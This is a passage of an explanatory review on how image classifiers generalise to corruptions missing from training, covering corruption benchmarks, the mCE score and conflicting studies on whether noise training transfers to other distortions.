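# How machine-learning models generalise to kinds of corruption and distribution shift absent from training

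## Corruptions, shift families and what counts as unseen

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "dog" or "fire engine", to a picture. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and they work best on pictures that resemble those examples. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of inputs in training and the distribution in use. It can greatly reduce accuracy even when a person would hardly notice the change. ResNet-50, a standard network of the late 2010s, correctly labels 76% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested it on copies of such photographs degraded by noise, blur, weather effects or compression in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, and its accuracy averaged 39%.

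The obvious remedy is to train on corrupted images as well. This works for the kinds of corruption in the training set, but how much it helps with other kinds is harder to say. Does a network that has learned to cope with noise also do better in fog, and would training on thirty kinds of corruption prepare it for a thirty-first? The same question comes up for robots, physics simulations and language models, but most of the experiments use images, which are easy to corrupt in controlled ways without changing what they show.

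### A shift that leaves the labels alone

Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $f$ for the classifier, a function from images to labels. Training pairs come from a source distribution $p_s(x,y)=p_s(x)\,p_s(y\mid x)$. The factor $p_s(x)$ describes which images turn up, and $p_s(y\mid x)$ describes which label goes with a given image. In use, the pairs come from a target distribution $p_t$. *Covariate shift* is the case in which the images change and the labelling rule does not:

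$$p_s(x)\neq p_t(x),\qquad p_s(y\mid x)=p_t(y\mid x).$$

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, apply this definition to corrupted images. Adding artificial fog to a photograph of a dog gives it pale, flat pixel values that are rare in a training set of clear photographs, so the distribution of $x$ changes, but the correct label is still "dog". The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them. Such shifts, which come from how pictures were made or gathered and not from a formula, are called natural shifts.

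A *corruption* is a function $c$ that turns a clean image into a spoiled one with the same label. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define a classifier's corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\,\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the ordinary distribution of images and labels and $C$ is a set of corruptions, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world. In words: the chance of a right answer on a corrupted image, averaged over corruptions. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, concerns the worst small change that an attacker could tailor to the classifier.

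Treating the two labelling rules as equal is an idealisation, because strong enough noise destroys the details that determined the label. A classifier can then recover the label only by luck.

### Augmentation, and why the test corruption must stay out of it

*Augmentation* means randomly altering training inputs while keeping their labels, so that the network becomes less sensitive to such alterations. Common examples are mirroring and cropping a photograph. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), a more elaborate method, runs an image through three separate chains of one to three operations each, such as rotating it or reducing its number of tones, and then blends the results with the original.

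A researcher can use the test corruption itself as a training augmentation. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) did so deliberately in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, and their networks outperformed human observers on the exact distortion they had trained on. That is useful to an engineer who knows which corruptions will occur in the camera's images, but it is no evidence about corruptions left out of training, because the network has only had to fit one more thing in its training data. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, call this kind of adaptation trivial, but it is not rare. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) counts 18 studies that used corruptions in both training and testing, and in 10 of them the two distributions appeared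 to match.

Researchers usually remove the test corruptions from the list of training augmentations, but the augmentations that remain can still resemble them. For AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the operations that change contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, along with one that blanks out part of the picture, and they used no noise or blur. They kept one that reduces the number of tones, and Rusak and colleagues point out that its effect looks rather like JPEG compression, which is in the test. Mintun and colleagues found something similar in a small experiment with motion blur. None of their networks had trained on motion blur, but those trained with augmentations that moved or warped the image did much better on it than a network trained on clean images, while colour changes brought no gain. Shifted copies of a picture laid over one another look like a blur.

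### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Most of the experiments use two benchmarks that Hendrycks and Dietterich released together. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruption types, at five severities each, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the set. CIFAR-10-C does the same to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. The corruption types fall into four categories, each of which also has one extra type for validation, used to tune a method before testing it.

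| Category | Test types | Extra validation type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle |
| Blur | defocus, glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transform, pixelate, JPEG | saturate |

Knowing three of these corruptions is enough to follow most of the argument. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to every pixel, much as a camera does in poor light. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, its five severities have standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. Speckle noise also varies randomly from pixel to pixel, but it tends to be larger in brighter pixels. Fog covers the whole scene with a generated cloud that differs for each image.

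Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test types, because doing so would lead them to overestimate robustness, and they provide four extra types for tuning. Schneider and colleagues use the extra four to choose one setting of their method. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) averages its CIFAR-10-C results over all 19 types, whereas the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) keeps to the 15. A score over 15 types is not comparable with one over 19, and the 19-type score is a less fair test of a method tuned on speckle noise, which is one of the extra four.

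The standard score on ImageNet-C is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE. Some corruptions are harder than others, so the formula divides a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as a fixed unit. If $E^{f}_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^{f}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}.$$

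Lower is better, and AlexNet itself scores 100%. Here is the calculation for a benchmark of only two corruptions. **All the error rates in this table are invented.**

| Error rate (%) at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, new model | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 250 |
| Gaussian noise, AlexNet | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 400 |
| Fog, new model | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 200 |
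| Fog, AlexNet | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 250 |

The corruption error is 250/400 = 62.5% for noise and 200/250 = 80% for fog, so the mCE is 71.25%. The model makes fewer errors in fog than in noise but scores worse there, because AlexNet's errors were much lower in fog. If extra training cuts the sum of the model's noise errors to 120 but leaves the fog errors unchanged, the noise term drops to 30% and the mCE to 55%.

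Real results show the same effect. When Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on speckle noise, its mCE fell from 77% to 68%. Based on their figures for each corruption, the three noise types account for about 70% of that fall, while the corruption error for fog stayed at 66%. The average is therefore a poor guide to transfer, and the scores for individual corruptions matter more. On CIFAR-10-C, most researchers report plain error rates without dividing by AlexNet's, but averaging those rates has the same problem.

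### Three meanings of "unseen"

A *shift family* is a group of shifts that an experimenter treats as one unit when deciding what to hold out of training. The unit may be a single corruption type or a whole category, and the phrase "unseen corruptions" does not always refer to the same unit in different papers. "Unseen" has at least three senses: a severity missing from training although its type was present, a type missing although its category was present, and a category missing altogether. Rusak and colleagues covered all three in their experiments. They took a ResNet-50 trained on clean images, trained it further with different kinds of noise, and measured accuracy averaged over the five severities.

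| Noise added in training | Accuracy on Gaussian noise (%) | Accuracy on fog (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 46 |
| Speckle | 55 | 46 |
| Gaussian, one strength (0.5) | 58 | 44 |
| Gaussian, the five test strengths | 67 | 45 |

A standard deviation of 0.5 is stronger than anything in the benchmark, so for the network in the third row every Gaussian test image has an *unseen severity of a known type*. It reaches 58%, well above the clean-trained network but 9 points below the one trained on the tested strengths. Such a gap can be small. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares classifiers trained on snow at severity 2 with others trained at severity 5. On the heaviest snow, two of the methods scored 2 to 3 points higher with the severity-5 training, while on mild snow the severity-2 versions were slightly ahead.

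For the speckle-trained network, Gaussian noise is an *unseen type in a known category*. The network reaches 55%, nearly as much as the one trained on Gaussian noise of the wrong strength. The 3-point difference is unreliable because the speckle network trained for only 10 passes through the data, compared with 30 to 90 for the Gaussian networks, and because Rusak and colleagues chose the strength of 0.5 after seeing scores on ImageNet-C itself.

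Many of the corruptions that the literature calls held out are of this intermediate kind. In *BIRD* (2025), networks trained on the 15 standard types teach student networks, which are then tested on speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains on 12 types and describes Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate as out-of-distribution. Yet each of these resembles corruptions in the training set. For example, a network trained on four kinds of blur is tested on a fifth. Mintun and colleagues judge these four validation types too similar to the test types to serve as a held-out set of dissimilar corruptions.

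Fog is an *unseen category* for every network in the table, and the gain disappears on it. The four accuracies are between 44% and 46%, and the clean-trained network does as well as the best of the others.

Corruption categories are still only rough groupings. Hendrycks and Dietterich class brightness as weather, while *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* classes it as digital. Mintun and colleagues found that glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels, behaved more like a noise than a blur. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) found that training on one of the blurs, noises, pixelation or JPEG compression often helps with the others, even across categories. Holding out all blurs while training on noise is therefore a weaker test than it sounds. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar,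 from corruptions chosen to be dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C.

A corruption can also stop being unseen after training. Schneider and colleagues took a trained ResNet-50 and recomputed the means and variances it uses to normalise its activations, using unlabelled test images that all shared one corruption. This lowered the mCE from 76.7% to 62.2%. The training set contained no corrupted images, but the network had been adapted to the corruption by the time it was scored. Such results should be reported separately from those of networks that must classify each image on its own.

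### Two reference accuracies

The speckle-trained network reaches 55% accuracy on Gaussian noise. Judging this result requires two baselines. The first is the same network trained only on clean data, which reaches 29%, so speckle training did help. The second is a *specialist*, a network trained directly on the corruption in question, which indicates how much improvement was possible. The specialist here was trained on the five test strengths and reaches 67%. Speckle training thus gained 26 of an attainable 38 points, or 68%.

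A score on an unseen corruption is easy to misread without both the clean-trained network's score and a specialist's. Noise training slightly lowered accuracy in fog, to 44% from the clean-trained network's 46%, but without that baseline 44% looks respectable beside 29% in noise. Without a specialist, a low score could mean either that nothing transferred or that the images are too degraded to recognise. Geirhos and colleagues could rule out the second explanation for their own data. Networks trained on all their distortions except one kind of noise scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise, where guessing would give 6.25%, while specialists exceeded 70%. They rightly treat the specialist's score as a lower bound on what is achievable, since a better method might score higher.

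Laugros and colleagues turn the same comparison into a formula. They first divide a network's accuracy on corruption $c$ by its accuracy on clean images, giving a robustness score $R_c$, so that a network that is simply better at everything gains no advantage. For corruptions 1 and 2, with networks $m_1$ and $m_2$ trained on each and a standard network $\mathrm{std}$ trained on clean images, the overlapping score is

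$$O_{1,2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{2}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{2}}{R^{m_2}_{2}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{1}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{1}}{R^{m_1}_{1}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{1}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction is the gain from training on the other corruption, divided by the specialist's gain. The score is 1 when the two corruptions are the same and 0 when neither helps with the other. Because the score averages the two directions, it would show only a middling overlap if training on noise helped with blur but training on blur did nothing for noise. Cases where training did harm cannot be seen because of the floor at zero. The fractions also become unstable where a specialist has little to gain. On brightness, for example, the clean-trained ResNet-50 already gets 68%, against 76% on untouched images, so a point or two of chance variation can change the result a lot.

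## Training on one distortion and testing on another

The simplest transfer experiment trains a network on one distortion and tests it on another. Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam of Arizona State University ran an early version. They had already found, in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), that blur and noise reduced the accuracy of every network they tested. In that paper they called training on low-quality images the obvious remedy but left it for later work.

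A year later, Dodge and Karam (2017) tried this in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned VGG16, a network already trained on ImageNet, by continuing its training in small steps from the existing weights. They trained one copy on images with Gaussian noise and another on images with Gaussian blur, each at random strengths. Half of the images in every batch (the small group processed between two weight updates) stayed clean. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 100 on the usual 0-to-255 pixel scale, or about 0.39 on the 0-to-1 scale, close to the heaviest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. They repeated the experiment on four image collections and averaged accuracy over all strengths of each distortion.

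| Collection | Test distortion | Clean-trained (%) | Trained on the other distortion (%) | Specialist (%) | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 50 classes | Blur | 28 | 30 | 67 | 5% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | Noise | 52 | 49 | 77 | −12% |
| Caltech101 | Blur | 35 | 40 | 71 | 14% |
| Caltech101 | Noise | 58 | 58 | 79 | 0% |
| Caltech256 | Blur | 20 | 19 | 40 | −5% |
| Caltech256 | Noise | 34 | 37 | 54 | 15% |
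| Scene67 | Blur | 14 | 17 | 35 | 14% |
| Scene67 | Noise | 20 | 22 | 49 | 7% |

The last column gives the gain as a share of the specialist's gain. A negative value means that training lowered accuracy. The individual shares are not very reliable, because the accuracies are rounded and the collections are small, but they average about 5%. Training on noise barely changed accuracy on blur, and vice versa.

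Dodge and Karam responded by keeping the separate networks and adding a small "gating" network that sets how much weight each one gets for a given image. On the 50 ImageNet classes, this combination reached 78% on noise and 68% on blur, slightly better than a single network trained on both. But it needs a separate network for every distortion, so it doesn't help with a distortion that nobody foresaw.

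### Leaving one noise out

The best-known negative result grew out of *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), which tested people and networks on photographs with added uniform noise. The noise changed every pixel by a random amount between −w and w, where w is the noise width. At a width of 0.1, human accuracy fell from 80.5% to 75.1%, while VGG-16 fell from 89.9% to 44.0% and the older AlexNet from 70.0% to 19.3%. In the heaviest noise, AlexNet and another network, GoogLeNet, classified nearly every image as "bottle".

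The larger study of 2018 extended the comparison to twelve distortions and 82,880 human trials. Observers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair. The networks chose from the same categories, so chance accuracy was 6.25% for both. People did better than the standard networks on most distortions. Geirhos and colleagues then asked how far training could close this gap.

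They trained 20 copies of ResNet-50 from random starting weights on a 16-category version of ImageNet with about a fifth of its images. The nine training conditions were ordinary colour photographs, greyscale, reduced contrast, blur, a high-pass filter that keeps only fine detail, phase noise (which scrambles the positions of the wave patterns that make up an image), rotation, uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise (which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white). Before adding uniform or salt-and-pepper noise, they converted the images to greyscale and cut the contrast to 30%.

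| Networks | Training images | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| A1 to A9 | One condition each | 100 |
| B1 to B9 | Half uniform noise, half one of the nine conditions | 200 |
| C1 and C2 | All conditions except one of the two noises | 200 |

The A networks, the specialists already mentioned, outperformed people on the distortions they were trained on, which was a new result. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, had also fine-tuned networks on noise or blur, but these remained well below human accuracy. However, that study used only 250 training images of ten dog breeds, and its human subjects could look for as long as they liked. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), networks tuned to a distortion came close to human accuracy except at the strongest levels. A standard network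 can therefore learn to recognise objects in heavy noise if its training includes that noise.

On distortions they had not been trained on, the A networks did slightly better than the clean-trained network in a few cases and worse in others. The clearest failure was between the two types of noise, which look much alike to a person. A network that did well on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa.

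The B networks, which had uniform noise added to their training set, did better than the A networks on the distortions they had trained on and on a few that they had not, but they had also trained for twice as long. B9 improved on A9 too, although both trained only on uniform noise and differed only in the length of training. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that much of the B networks' advantage may come from the extra passes. This cannot be checked for the other eight conditions, because the experiment had no single-distortion networks trained for 200 passes.

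C1 and C2 come closest to the question of whether a varied training set prepares a network for something new. Each reached high accuracy on all eight of its training conditions, so one network had room for all of them. On the missing noise, as already mentioned, accuracy was only 11 to 14%, while a specialist exceeded 70%. Because the clean-trained network was itself close to chance on both noises, chance can serve as the starting point for working out how much of the possible gain the training delivered:

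$$\frac{11-6.25}{70-6.25}\approx 7\%,\qquad \frac{14-6.25}{70-6.25}\approx 12\%.$$

These are upper limits because the specialist's true figure was above 70%. Eight training conditions, including one that looks much like the test noise, recovered at most about an eighth of what training directly on that noise could achieve.

### Gaussian noise that helped elsewhere

Two years later Rusak and colleagues, who included some of the same Tübingen researchers, reported nearly the opposite. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half of each batch, and a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best. Accuracy on the twelve ImageNet-C corruptions outside the noise category rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

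How well the training transferred depended on the choice of noise. The network trained on the five test strengths was the better of the two on Gaussian noise, but it did not transfer best, reaching only 45.2% on the twelve other corruptions. Training on speckle noise gave about 44.6%, estimated from the rounded scores for each corruption.

The gain averaged 4.8 points but varied widely between corruptions. Training with noise of strength 0.5 raised accuracy on glass blur from 27% to 38%, on pixelation from 45% to 55%, on JPEG compression from 53% to 62% and on defocus blur from 39% to 47%. These four corruptions account for almost two thirds of the total gain. Accuracy rose by about 2 points on snow, did not change on brightness and contrast, and fell by about 2 points on fog. Laugros and colleagues found that the corruptions that gained most overlap with noise, so the label "non-noise" is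 misleading for them, even though the network saw no examples of them in training.

Rusak and colleagues did not train specialist networks for the twelve corruptions, so the largest possible gain has to be estimated. A specialist is unlikely to do better on corrupted images than an ordinary network does on clean ones, so the clean accuracy of 76.1% can serve as a ceiling. The gain was then 4.8 of a possible 33.8 points, or 14%. The true share is probably higher, because real specialists would fall short of that ceiling. Still, the gain is modest when measured in the same way as the results of Geirhos and colleagues, and is weaker evidence against them than it first appeared.

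The results conflict more sharply on whether training on one type of noise helps with another. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on ImageNet-C's impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, from 24% to 57%, whereas Geirhos and colleagues had found almost no transfer between salt-and-pepper and uniform noise.

### Training against the worst noise

If Gaussian noise helps, a noise chosen to be as harmful as possible might help more. Rusak and colleagues call their version of this idea *adversarial noise training*. A second, very small network, the generator, learns to produce noise that confuses the classifier, and the classifier learns to withstand it. Writing $\theta$ for the classifier's weights, $\phi$ for the generator's, $\delta$ for the noise and $\mathcal{L}$ for the classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong its answers are), the objective is

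$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\epsilon .$$

The last condition fixes the overall size of the noise, since otherwise the generator could win by drowning the picture. Training goes as follows.

1. The generator receives random numbers drawn from a normal distribution and turns them into noise. It handles each pixel separately, so neighbouring pixels get independent noise, and at the start its output is Gaussian.
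2. The program rescales the noise to the fixed size $\epsilon$, adds it to a photograph and clips the result to valid pixel values. For the main version $\epsilon$ is 135, the average size of Gaussian noise of strength 0.5 after clipping.
3. The generator's weights change so as to increase the classifier's loss.
4. The classifier's weights change so as to reduce it. Half of its batch is clean, 30% carries noise from the current generator, and 20% carries noise from saved earlier ones, so that the classifier does not forget noises it has already learned to handle.
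5. Three times in each pass through the data, a new generator trained from scratch against the current classifier replaces the old one. This keeps the search from getting stuck on one kind of noise.

The generator learns one distribution of noise that works against images in general, without taking the photograph as input. Ordinary adversarial training instead tailors a perturbation to each image.

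Rusak and colleagues measured the effect by increasing the noise on each test image until the classifier made a mistake. The table gives the median noise level needed to cause a mistake, so a higher number means a more robust network.

| Training | Gaussian noise needed | Learned noise needed | Accuracy on the 12 non-noise corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 39.0 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.5 | 74.8 | 31.8 | 47.1 |
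| Adversarial noise | 136.7 | 95.4 | 47.7 |

The method works very well against noise. The learned noise has to be three times as large to fool this network as the one trained on Gaussian noise. The advantage shrinks to 0.6 points outside the noise category, and it disappears without the saved earlier generators, when accuracy is 46.5%.

In one variant, the generator takes 3-by-3 blocks of pixels as input, so the noise can form small clumps. This variant averages 47.0% on the non-noise corruptions, no better than plain Gaussian noise, but it reaches 39% on snow, compared with 36% for the version with independent pixels. Rusak and colleagues attribute the gain on snow to the clumps looking like snowflakes. That fits the Gaussian results, where training also transferred to the corruption that the noise resembled.

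The best result in the study, 50.6%, came from combining the clumped noise with *stylised* training images, which are photographs redrawn with the textures of paintings. Stylised images without noise training gave 46.6%, and AugMix, which used neither, reached 50.4%. Using a more harmful noise therefore helped less than using a different kind of augmentation.

### Where the disagreement comes from

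The two Tübingen studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to explain the conflict. Rusak and colleagues point to the severity of the noise, but the studies also differ in the starting weights, the share of clean images and the difficulty of the test. Other experiments have examined some of these factors, though only the share of clean images has been tested in a reasonably controlled way.

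Rusak and colleagues describe the noise in the 2018 study as vastly more severe than their own. Converting the 2018 noise widths to equivalent standard deviations at full contrast gives a rough check. Uniform noise of width $w$ has a standard deviation of $w/\sqrt{3}$, and reducing the picture to 30% contrast makes the noise more than three times as strong relative to the picture. The equivalent standard deviation is therefore about $w/(0.3\sqrt{3})$, if clipping is ignored. The seven non-zero widths in the 2018 study, from 0.03 to 0.9, correspond to about 0.06 to 1.7. Three of them exceed the 0.5 that Rusak and colleagues trained with, and the largest is more than three times as strong. The other four lie roughly within the range of ImageNet-C.

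So the description is right for the upper levels but not for the whole range. Rusak and colleagues showed that transfer depends on the strength of the training noise, but they did not repeat the 2018 design with weaker noise, so severity is still only a proposed explanation for the 2018 failure. That explanation also does not fit Dodge and Karam's experiment, where the noise never went above about 0.39 and training on it still did little to improve performance on blur.

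Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network, whose useful features might make it easier to learn a tolerance that carries over to other distortions. Rusak and colleagues trained a network from scratch with Gaussian noise for 120 passes over the training data and got worse results than with fine-tuning, though they do not report how much worse.

Better evidence that transfer can occur without pretraining comes from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), which trained an InceptionV3 network from scratch with noise of random strength up to 0.4 on every image. Rusak and colleagues list its scores beside those of an InceptionV3 that they fine-tuned. On average across the twelve non-noise corruptions, the network trained from scratch gained 4.0 points (39.4% to 43.4%) and the fine-tuned one gained 4.9 (42.0% to 46.9%). The gains differed much more on the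 three noise corruptions, where they were about 4 and 20 points respectively. Fine-tuning may therefore help, but it hardly determines whether anything transfers beyond noise. Nor is it enough by itself, since Dodge and Karam also fine-tuned.

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch, adding Gaussian noise to either all the images in each batch or half of them, leaving the rest clean. They used scores on the test corruptions to choose the best noise strength for each method. On CIFAR-10, this was 0.05 when all the images were noisy and 0.1 when half were.

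| CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | No noise | Noise on every image | Noise on half the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 51.4 | 76.8 | 87.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 76.0 | 79.3 |
| Motion blur | 79.1 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.5 |
| Zoom blur | 79.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Average of the 12 non-noise types | 80.1 | 79.4 | 83.9 |

Adding noise to every training image slightly lowers average accuracy on corruptions outside the noise category, while adding it to half of them raises that average by almost 4 points, close to the gain that Rusak and colleagues found on ImageNet-C. Whether noise training helps or harms accuracy on motion, defocus and zoom blur depends on the training recipe.

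Kireev and colleagues offer a geometrical reason. An image with $d$ pixel values can be treated as a point in $d$-dimensional space, and adding noise moves the point. When $d$ is large, Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ moves it by almost exactly $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ every time. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so noise of strength 0.05 moves it by about 2.77, give or take roughly 1%. The noisy versions of a photograph therefore lie on a thin shell around it, and training on them alone does not teach the network what to do inside the shell. Kireev and colleagues measured the loss at different noise strengths and found that it was lowest just below 0.05 and rose for both weaker and stronger noise. They use the term *σ-overfitting* for this adaptation to the amount of noise as well as its type. Including clean images in training adds examples at the centre of the shell.

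On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy over all 15 corruptions was 47.5% for the network trained without noise, 46.7% with noise on every image and 55.2% with noise on half. For the network trained with noise on every image, the best noise strength was 0.001, which adds barely any noise and was the weakest in the final set tested.

Other experiments agree in part. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019), training with plain Gaussian noise left the relative error on the non-noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C almost unchanged, at 0.995. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) found that training VGG-19 on images with a single level of noise lowered its accuracy on clean images, but mixing in clean images prevented this drop. In *The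 Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), adding noise to as little as 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images substantially reduced the loss on that same noise, although the experiment did not measure transfer to other types.

The use of clean images in training therefore explains much of the disagreement about Gaussian noise, but not the failure of C1 and C2. About one in eight of those networks' training images was an ordinary colour photograph, and the strengths of the distortions varied. Dodge and Karam left half of each batch clean and still found little transfer. Clean images seem to prevent noise training from doing damage, which makes some transfer possible but does not guarantee it.

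**Easier test corruptions.** On the twelve corruptions behind the positive result, the clean-trained ResNet-50 already classified 42% of images correctly, so many of its errors may have been near misses that a little extra robustness could correct. On the noises in the 2018 study, the clean-trained network was close to guessing. A network could become somewhat more tolerant of such noise without its score showing it, because it would still fail on almost every image.

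This is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it directly. A direct test would run the fine-tuned network on the 2018 images, or the 2018 networks on ImageNet-C. The results of Kireev and colleagues count slightly against it, because noise training helped more at the heaviest severity than at the mildest. Training with half-noisy batches gained 3.4 points at the mildest severity and 17.9 at the heaviest on CIFAR-10-C, and 2.9 and 9.4 on the ImageNet-100 version. However, those averages include the noise corruptions, which probably account for much of the gain at the heavy end, and the benchmark's strongest noise is much weaker than the strongest in the 2018 study.

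### A repetition with a transformer

All the networks so far are convolutional networks, which build up a representation of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) reports that transformers withstand corruption better than convolutional networks. This does not show whether transformers transfer what they learn from one corruption to another, and the results from 2018 and 2020 may not apply to them.

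In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six copies of ViT-B/16, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet and a larger collection. Each copy was trained on 10,000 images with one of three levels of Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. The blur-trained copies' accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to between 72.5% and 75.3%, depending on the level of blur in training. The noise-trained copies likewise improved on noisy images. Training on one distortion had little or no effect on accuracy on the other, and accuracy on clean images stayed about the same.

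This agrees with Dodge and Karam's result from nine years earlier, at milder levels of distortion and with a very different network. It is weaker evidence against Rusak and colleagues. With 1,000 test images, chance can move an accuracy by about 1.5 points, so the experiment would probably have detected a gain like the 8 points on defocus blur but could easily have missed a gain of 2 points. The fine-tuning sets also contained only corrupted images, an approach that worsened results on three of the four blurs for Kireev and colleagues. Gao and colleagues left transfer within a family for future work, so they did not test a transformer on one type of noise after training it on another, the pairing that had failed most strikingly in 2018.

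## Measuring how similar a training shift is to a test shift

In many of these experiments, training helped with corruptions that looked like something in the training set. Clumped noise helped with snow, and shifted copies of a picture helped with motion blur. But networks don't always generalise between corruptions that look similar to a person. Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise look much alike, yet networks trained on one were close to chance on the other. Researchers can also easily find a resemblance after seeing which corruptions improved. To test fairly whether similarity predicts improvement, they need a measure of similarity that they can compute without knowing the error rates. Mintun and colleagues built one.

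### Transforms as points

Mintun and colleagues compare images by their activations in the last hidden layer of a trained classifier, the list of numbers from which the network computes its final scores. Comparing pixel values would not work, because moving a photograph one pixel to the left changes most of them but leaves the photograph looking the same. Other researchers had already used such layers to judge how alike two images look. The new step was to compare *transforms*, a term that covers both augmentations and corruptions.

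1. Train a classifier using only the ordinary augmentation for its task, so that its features do not depend on the augmentations under study. For CIFAR-10, this was a WideResNet-40-2, a common convolutional network.
2. Pick 100 training images at random and keep the same ones throughout.
3. Apply the transform to each image and subtract the clean image's activations from those of the altered image.
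4. Average the differences over the images.

If $\hat f(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, and $\mathbb{D}_S$ is the fixed set of images, the feature of a transform $t$ is

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathbb{D}_S}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Subtracting removes much of what is specific to each picture, and averaging leaves the typical change the transform causes. The distance between two transforms is the straight-line distance between their features.

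Suppose the hidden layer had only two units and $\mathbb{D}_S$ only two images (all numbers here are invented). Fog changes the activations of the first image from (1, 2) to (4, 5) and those of the second from (0, 1) to (3, 6). The differences are (3, 3) and (3, 5), so the feature of fog is their average, (3, 4).

Most augmentations are random. One draw may rotate an image by 5 degrees and the next by 20. Because each draw has its own feature vector, an augmentation scheme corresponds to a cloud of points in feature space, as does a corruption such as Gaussian noise.

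### The nearest sample and the average

There are several ways to measure the distance between two clouds. The simplest is to compare their centres. If $\mu_a$ is the average feature of an augmentation scheme and $\mu_c$ that of a corruption, this gives

$$d_{\mathrm{MMD}}=\lVert\mu_a-\mu_c\rVert .$$

Mintun and colleagues call this MMD because it is a simple case of a standard statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy. Their own measure, *minimal sample distance* (MSD), keeps the centre of the corruption but replaces the centre of the scheme with its closest sampled point:

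$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\lVert f(a)-\mu_c\rVert ,$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is a finite sample of the scheme's augmentations. In the experiments, $\mathbb{A}$ held 100,000 augmentations, and the centre of each corruption was an average over 100 draws.

The invented fog at (3, 4) shows how the two can disagree.

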